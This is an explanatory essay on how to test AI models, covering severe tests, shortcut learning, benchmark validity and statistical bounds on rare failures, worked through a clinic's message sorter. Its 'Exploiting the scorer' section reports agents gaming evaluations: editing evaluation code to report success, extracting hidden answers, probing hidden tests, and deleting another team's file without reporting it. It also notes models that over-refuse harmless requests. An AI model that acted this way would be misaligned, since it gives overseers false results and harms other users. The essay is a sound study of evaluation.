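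### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo set out a similar standard in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). On her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. She calls a test that meets this standard *severe*.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose a sorter misses 8 of the 300 Spanish messages. This is strong evidence that its miss rate is below 6%, because a sorter with a 6% miss rate would miss more than 8 of them 99.4% of the time. It is poor evidence that the rate is below 2%, because a sorter with a 2% miss rate would miss 8 or fewer 85% of the time.

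Bayesian critics, including the philosopher Colin Howson, object that severity doesn't account for how often such claims are true. In a much-discussed example, a student called Isaac passes a demanding test of college readiness but may still be more likely unready than ready, because hardly any student in his town is ready. Mayo replies that the town's record is a fact about where Isaac came from, and that using it would require him to score higher than a student from elsewhere to show the same ability.

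Mayo's reply is persuasive about fairness to Isaac, but the clinic has to decide whether to rely on a product. If only one sorter in a thousand kept the Spanish limit, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 145 would raise the probability that a sorter keeps it to only about 13%. But the clinic rarely knows this base rate. An evaluator can leave the estimate to readers by publishing two probabilities of passing, one for sorters that keep the limit and one for sorters that don't.

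Another dispute is whether the tester's plan for when to stop affects the evidence. A vendor might add Spanish messages one at a time and stop as soon as the observed miss rate looks good. Some statisticians hold that 8 misses in 300 is the same evidence whether or not the vendor planned this. Mayo disagrees, because such a plan makes it easier for a bad sorter to pass. Her view suits the clinic, which is deciding what kind of vendor test to accept and so has reason to care how often such tests mislead.

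The most serious difficulty in testing AI is that nobody can list every way an incapable model might pass. The figure of 0.6% allows for luck in the draw of messages, but not for a clue in the test files that gives away the answers. Mayo accepts that severity often can't be calculated, and asks testers to look for specific ways the claim could be wrong and check each one.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) gives a medical example. About 34% of the scans from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, and a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital a scan came from. A network trained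 on scans from both hospitals could therefore raise its score by recognising the hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.815 on scans from a third.

The clinic could create a shortcut by accident. Suppose its software adds the line "forwarded to on-call nurse" after staff have dealt with an urgent message. A sorter that relies on this line will do very well on exported messages and fail on new ones, which don't have it yet.

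A model can rely on a shortcut and still deserve to pass. If patients with urgent problems write more often at night, a sorter that relies on the time of day may stay within a limit on its average miss rate for as long as the pattern lasts. But it may exceed a separate limit on the miss rate for patients who write by day. The clinic has to ask whether the clue will be present, and equally reliable, in all the cases its contract covers.

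### Challenge sets, contrast sets and behavioural tests

Researchers designed several kinds of test to catch shortcuts. The original studies, from 2018 to 2020, used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the test designs are still useful. Jacovi and colleagues cite two of these designs, contrast sets and behavioural testing, as ways to evaluate reliability.

Much of this work concerned natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. The task should be impossible without the first, but the classifier was right about 67% of the time on a benchmark called SNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. The people who wrote the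 sentences had left clues in them, such as negation words, which were more common in contradictions.

A *challenge set* contains cases on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assumed one sentence implied another whenever the two shared the same words. Their set, HANS, was built so that this rule was right half the time. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The models had done well on an ordinary benchmark. On HANS they were nearly always right when the rule was right and mostly wrong when it wasn't, often with accuracy close to zero.

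Models that also trained on examples like those in HANS did very well on it. They may have learned some grammar, or only how to handle sentences built from the same templates. A challenge set gives the best protection against false passes when the developer doesn't know which shortcut it targets.

*Contrast sets* test both sides of a decision. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test cases from ten language benchmarks, usually changes that altered the right answer. Models scored lower on the changed cases, by as much as 25% in some benchmarks.

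The clinic could write pairs of messages such as "I've had chest pain since this morning" and "My chest pain last year turned out to be nothing, can I have a copy of the scan?" A sorter that flags every message containing "chest pain" gets half of these messages right, but it scores zero if the clinic counts a pair only when both answers are right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for *behavioural testing* based on how programmers test software. Evaluators list the abilities a model should have and write three kinds of test for them. The first kind uses simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one name with another. Directional tests make a change that should move the output a particular way. For example, adding "and now I can't breathe" to a message should never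 make the sorter stop flagging it. Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled messages, only a rule for how the output should change.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial systems that rated text as positive, negative or neutral. Three of them misclassified sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" at least nine times in ten. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. These tests can only find faults that someone thinks to test for. If nobody at the clinic knows that older patients often describe a heart attack as indigestion, no one will write a test for it.

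### Scores that leave out part of the contract

A model that uses no shortcut can also pass without keeping the contract if the scoring rule omits something the contract requires. If the clinic counts a message as caught whenever the sorter flags it, a sorter that takes three hours to flag messages will pass, even though the contract is meant to get them to a nurse promptly.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from tests of AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. They report a finding that project maintainers would not have accepted half of the code repairs that passed on SWE-bench. They argue that evaluators should read the logs, which record everything the agent saw and did, because a pass or fail result leaves out nearly all of that information.

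In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. They examined 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are few, and both models are old. But an airline that chose by the overall score would not have seen this difference, and real customers may push more often than simulated ones.

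The score may also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property that the evaluator says it measures. One way to check it is to see whether tests of the same property agree with one another more than with tests of other properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is said to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared their rankings of the models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on how models formatted their answers, leaving 48.

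Benchmarks of the same safety concept often disagreed. Among those for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, many pairs of rankings had a correlation near or below zero. Reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so the two kinds may not be measuring separate abilities.

Test format accounted for some of the agreement. Desai and colleagues separated multiple-choice tests, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers that another language model graded. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they compared only tests graded by a language model with all the rest, a shared concept no longer predicted extra agreement.

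Their clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that developers often report alone when they release a model. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A biased model that reasons well enough to notice the missing information could therefore pass.

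Desai and colleagues don't claim that every disagreement shows a bad test. Bias may consist of several properties that don't go together, and sound tests of different properties should then disagree. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Whether a disagreement comes from a bad test or from different kinds of bias, a buyer has reason not to treat a pass on one "bias" benchmark as evidence about every kind.

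They also found that models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model could get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything, just as a sorter could meet every limit on missed messages by flagging everything. Testing the model on harmless requests as well prevents that kind of false pass.

### Exploiting the scorer

AI agents add a further problem because they can act on the test itself. The cases Kirgis and colleagues collected include agents that found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, copied the official fix from a software project's later history, or changed the evaluation code to report success.

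How often this happens varies greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. A scorer that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

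These rates depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, which it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. The rates can't be used to correct scores on other tests, but they show that when an evaluator compares two agents, one may have cheated much more than the other.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard software for running agents. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

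METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's actions were the same in every case. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

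How to count cheating depends on the contract. A company that wants software written within its rules should count it as failure, since an agent that breaks the rules has not done the job. But such a failure doesn't show that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly. METR also wanted to know whether the model was capable enough to automate AI research, and for that question underestimating the model is the dangerous mistake. METR concluded that it was not capable enough, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on its own time-horizon estimates. METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

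Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route may fail if the setting changes slightly. They are answering the objection that such an agent has still succeeded. An agent that reads the answer from a hidden file, for example, won't have that file in ordinary work. But if the agent finds a faster legitimate method that will also be available in use, the evaluator should count it as a success and correct the test.

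### Capable models that fail

The opposite error is a *false fail*, in which a model that can keep the contract fails the test. Jacovi and colleagues rule this out too, by requiring that a model fail only if it can't keep the contract.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to AI an old distinction from the study of the mind. *Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does in a particular situation. People who know an answer may fail to give it if the question is unclear or they have no time. Firestone argues that researchers should allow for the same possibility in machines before concluding that a machine lacks an ability.

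Flawed test tasks can change a score a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline to be flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, the average probability that an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

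That increase probably overstates what a random audit would have found, because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed. Their method was good at finding false fails but less likely to find flawed tasks that agents passed. They used language models to pick out suspect tasks, then checked each one by hand. They also list other causes of false fails, including a scoring bug in one of METR's task collections that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and evaluations that count a refusal to attempt a task as an inability to do it.

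A failure of performance matters to the clinic if its cause is also present in daily use. Suppose the test software cuts every message off after 200 characters, and the sorter misses patients who mention their chest pain at the end. If the software in daily use sends whole messages, the failure comes only from the test, and the clinic should fix the test. If it cuts messages off too, those patients will wait just as long, however capable the sorter is. The contract should therefore cover the sorter together with the software around it.

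When the contract says that a model *can't* do something, failing the tasks counts as a pass, so a test that underrates the model leads to misplaced trust instead of misplaced distrust. For example, an evaluator might want to confirm that a model can't plan a cyberattack. If the attack tasks are broken or the model lacks a tool that criminals have, a capable model will fail them and the evaluator will wrongly call it safe. Improving the test conditions therefore protects the public as well as the model's reputation.

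### Tests unlike real use

Many discriminating tests are deliberately unrepresentative, so it is fair to ask what they can show about use. Critics have raised this objection strongly against METR's time horizons. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. For example, a program can score every METR task, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's charts suggest.

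METR has tried to narrow the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update. The update includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

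The critics are right that such tests can't estimate how often a model will fail in use. Suppose testers pick 200 urgent messages because they look hard, and the sorter misses 60 of them. That 30% miss rate describes only those 200 messages. If the sorter misses messages of this kind at the same rate in use, they add 0.6 percentage points to its overall miss rate when they make up 2% of urgent traffic, and 6 points when they make up 20%. The clinic can't tell whether the sorter meets its 2% limit without knowing how common these messages are and whether the 200 are typical of them.

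A hard test can still show that a model breaks some contracts. If the contract is never to miss a message about suicide, for example, a single miss breaks it, however testers found the message and however rare its wording is. A test can also settle one clause at a time, as the 300 Spanish messages do for the Spanish limit, but only if they are a random sample of urgent Spanish messages. If testers had picked the hardest 300, 30 misses would not show that the sorter misses more than 5% of all urgent Spanish messages.

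Knowing whether a test is harder or easier than real use also helps. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so a model that fails one will probably fail a messier version of it, but passing is weaker evidence that it can do the messier version. The reverse is true of the clinic's hard messages, since a sorter that catches nearly all of them will probably catch the plain ones. Both inferences assume that a model that can handle the harder case can also handle the easier one. CheckList found that commercial systems in regular use failed on sentences any child would understand, so this assumption may not hold. The clinic should therefore include some plain messages in its hard test, such as "I have chest pain and my left arm is numb".

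## How many clean results a claim about rare failures needs

In last year's test, the clinic's sorter missed 15 of 1,000 urgent messages. Suppose none of the 15 came from a patient whose life was in danger. That would not show that the sorter almost never makes a *dangerous miss*, a failure to flag a life-threatening emergency. A failure that happens once in several thousand messages will probably not show up in a sample of 1,000, even if the sample perfectly matches the messages in use.

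### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a random urgent message leads to a dangerous miss. The chance that n independent messages lead to none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, the clinic looks for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

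p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 messages, the bound is 0.3%. If the clinic receives 100,000 messages a year, 5,000 of them urgent, a rate of 0.3% would mean 15 dangerous misses a year. The true rate may be far lower, since a sorter that never made a dangerous miss would have produced the same result.

| Urgent messages tested, no dangerous miss | Highest rate left open | Dangerous misses a year at that rate | Messages nurses must label |
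|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | one in 67 years | 20 million |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases. The last row would take the clinic 200 years of messages. A single dangerous miss in the sample would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. (The intervals given earlier for the sorter's miss rates left 2.5% at each end. On that stricter basis, the bound after a clean result is about 3.7/n.)

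### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. Injuries are easier, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about those.

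The 275 million miles are a minimum, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably have about three deaths in that distance and fail the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would require driving 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths on the way. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015.

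### Testing software according to its use

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to construct an *operational profile*, which StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines as the complete set of a system's operations with the probability of each. For a telephone product, the operations might include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. The profile describes how people will use the system, as the deployment distribution does for an AI model.

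Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in use, much as Jacovi and colleagues later did. They add that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system whose reliability in its beta test, a trial before general release, differed from what its engineers had expected. The engineers attributed the gap to a difference in operational profile.

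Even a perfect profile doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

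Some systems can process inputs much faster in a test than they receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, testers could reach the same standard in about 1.3 years. The clinic's sorter could likewise process a year of messages overnight. But testers also have to check whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing it. At the clinic, testing can go only as fast as the nurses label messages.

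Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability took more testing than the one before. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

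They also worked out what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior view of the program, the probability that it runs for a further time t after running for t₀ without a failure is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To expect an even chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have seen a billion clean hours. Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability. The international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems recommends statistical testing. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

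### Clean sheets on safety benchmarks

Developers of language models often report that a model produced no harmful output on a set of prompts written to provoke it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a result provides. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, and uses elementary mathematics. Kaur credits the underlying bound to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

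Kaur compares a riskier model, which gives harmful outputs at rate p₁, with a safer one, which gives them at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet on n independent prompts is

LR = [(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)]^n

(Kaur uses the inverse, so smaller numbers favour the safer model.) The table shows the results for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, when the safer model's rate is half the riskier model's.

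| Riskier model's harm rate | Its chance of a clean sheet | Likelihood ratio | Even odds on the safer model become | Prompts for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 93% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.30 | 56% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% | 92,097 |

The same clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one. It still supports the zero-failure bound, which for 520 prompts is 0.57%, or one harmful output in 174. Kaur recommends that developers report this bound, not just that they saw no harmful outputs.

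How large a ratio an evaluator needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers it 100 times as costly to release an unsafe model as to delay a safe one, needs a ratio of at least 100. For small rates, the number of prompts required for a ratio of k is roughly

n ≈ ln k / (p₁ − p₀)

If evaluators can run at most N prompts, this formula also gives a harm rate below which even N clean results can't reach the required ratio. Kaur sets N at 100,000 and keeps the safer model's harm rate at half the riskier model's. Even a ratio of 2 is then impossible to reach if the riskier model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and a ratio of 100 is impossible below about 9 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures for the most serious ones. The limit of 100,000 is also an assumption, and cheap automatic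 scoring could raise it, though a tenfold increase would lower these thresholds only tenfold.

The main formulas and figures are correct, but one of Kaur's comparisons is easy to misread. Kaur writes that when the riskier model's harm rate is 1%, seeing no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as seeing exactly one. Both results favour the safer model, because the riskier model would give about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. One harmful output counts against the model only when the riskier rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than no harmful outputs only when that rate is below about 0.13%.

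### Fewer trials with a sharper test

The formula applies to any test procedure if we replace the two harm rates with the probabilities that the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, q₁, and in a safe one, q₀. Suppose an expert's week-long campaign to make a model fail succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. Three independent campaigns that find nothing give a ratio of 729.

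A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five that find nothing give a ratio of only 7.6, less than one of the sharper campaigns. (A caption in Kaur's paper claims that these two results differ by two orders of magnitude. The table beneath it gives 3.17 and 2.92 bits, which are nearly equal.)

All these success rates are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't estimate them for any real procedure. To measure q₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The clinic could ask the vendor for a copy of the sorter with a planted fault and see whether its testers find the fault. This would measure how well they find faults like the planted one, but real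 faults may be different.

The number of trials is also easy to inflate. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires a different expert who starts again without knowing the first one's results. Like other deliberately hard tests, these campaigns don't measure how often failures happen in use. They help an evaluator decide which of two kinds of model they are testing, so the conclusion depends on how well the two kinds are described.

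### Two safety benchmarks and real user queries

Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations to see how closely the benchmarks resemble real use. On a scale of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. A second measure based on a neural network gave almost the same numbers.

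Some of that gap is unsurprising, because prompts that all ask for something harmful will resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur also acknowledges a limit of the comparison: the collection represents ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate deliberate misuse, so the benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Until someone does, passing every test in either benchmark bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in that benchmark.

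### When failures come in groups

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 clean messages consist of 100 groups of 100 near-identical messages, and the sorter either handles a whole group correctly or fails on all of it. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.03%. If n messages fall into groups of m that succeed or fail together, the bound is 3m/n.

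Real correlations are weaker than this but still matter. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose 520 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The correction used earlier for repeated messages from one patient divides the sample size by 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

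The correction is harder to calculate when a test produces no failures, because evaluators normally estimate the correlation by checking whether failures fall in the same groups. They have to estimate it instead from another test, or from graded scores that show how close each output came to failing.

Developers can also leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses an example from the documentation for Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

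Assuming independence can also make a combination of two systems look far safer than it is. Suppose the clinic runs two different sorters and sends a message to a nurse if either flags it. If each has a dangerous miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they both miss the same emergency once in a million messages. The clinic could then support a one-in-a-million claim with a few thousand tests of each. But suppose 1% of messages are hard, and each sorter independently misses a tenth of those and nothing else. Each still has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but both miss the same message once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

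Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and they cite experiments that found such failures. To learn how often two sorters fail together, the clinic would have to test them together, which takes as many cases as testing a single sorter to the same standard.

### Starting from prior evidence

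A clinic that already has good reason to think a sorter is safe needs fewer clean test results. A full Bayesian analysis requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. When the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those prior probabilities, and few people can justify a complete set of them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The evaluator gives only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Of all the complete priors that agree with this statement, their method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is no higher than a less ambitious limit p is then at least

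θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the clinic wants 95% confidence that dangerous misses happen at most once in 10,000 urgent messages, and the vendor aimed for once in 100,000. Counting alone requires about 30,000 clean messages. The formula requires about 17,300 if the clinic was already 80% sure that the vendor had met its goal, and about 8,300 if it was 90% sure. If the clinic was only 50% sure, the formula requires about 32,700, slightly more than counting alone. These figures are only loosely comparable with the one from counting, because the formula's 95% is the probability that the sorter meets the limit, unlike the 95% in the rule of three.

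The saving depends on the 80% or 90% being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simulations, on how similar systems turned out, or on a separate safety mechanism simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. The clinic's rule that sends listed phrases straight to a nurse is one such mechanism, though it covers only those phrases. A vendor's record is weaker support than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which someone who starts with no view of a vendor and sees n successes in n products should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90% if the new product is similar to the old ones and the clinic can somehow know that all eight met a one-in-100,000 goal.

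Zhao and colleagues developed the method partly as a reply to Kalra and Paddock. In a later mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author argues that nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Testing risky cases more heavily

The clinic can also test more of the messages where it expects dangerous misses, then weight the result by how common those messages are. Suppose 1% of urgent messages are vague descriptions of serious symptoms, and the sorter catches every emergency in a random sample of 3,000 of them. The upper bound on the miss rate for vague messages is then 0.1%. Because only 1% of urgent messages are vague, they add at most 0.001% to the overall rate, or one dangerous miss in 100,000 urgent messages. A random sample of all urgent messages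 would have to be a hundred times larger to support the same bound.

This works only if the clinic knows where the failures are. The other 99% of messages also count toward the overall failure rate, and the 3,000 tests provide no evidence about them. If the clinic tests 3,000 of those messages as well and again finds no failures, the overall bound is about 0.1%, no better than from a random sample. To claim a failure rate of one in 100,000, the clinic has to assume that dangerous misses hardly ever happen on plainly worded messages.

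The clinic receives only about 50 vague urgent messages a year, so collecting 3,000 would take 60 years. Staff could write some or borrow them from other clinics, but then someone would have to show that they resemble the clinic's own messages.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting clean results treats every success alike, although some may have come close to failure. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if it were repeated a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study largely by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast what a much larger set would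 contain.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−b)

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, the negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.56% and one in 100,000 about 2%. In practice, the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest values in the small set.

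They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using a language model to generate 100,000 queries for each. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of 50.

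Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given threshold were better, with average errors equivalent to a factor of six or seven. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, the average error of these forecasts was equivalent to a factor of 20.

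Errors of this size would be unacceptable in a certificate, but a developer can still use the forecasts to spot a model that is likely to fail once millions of people use it, even though its test record is clean. The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes, and they point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may receive billions of queries.

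The method also assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of the near misses in the test. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this kind of assumption for conventional software, where a failure comes from a specific combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Language models seem to behave more smoothly, at least in these experiments. If the clinic's sorter gives each message an urgency score, the clinic could try the method by checking how far above the threshold the lowest-scoring emergencies were. But if the sorter fails only on messages that contain an unusual character, every other emergency may score well above the threshold, and the extrapolation will not predict the failures.

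## When the model can tell a test from real use

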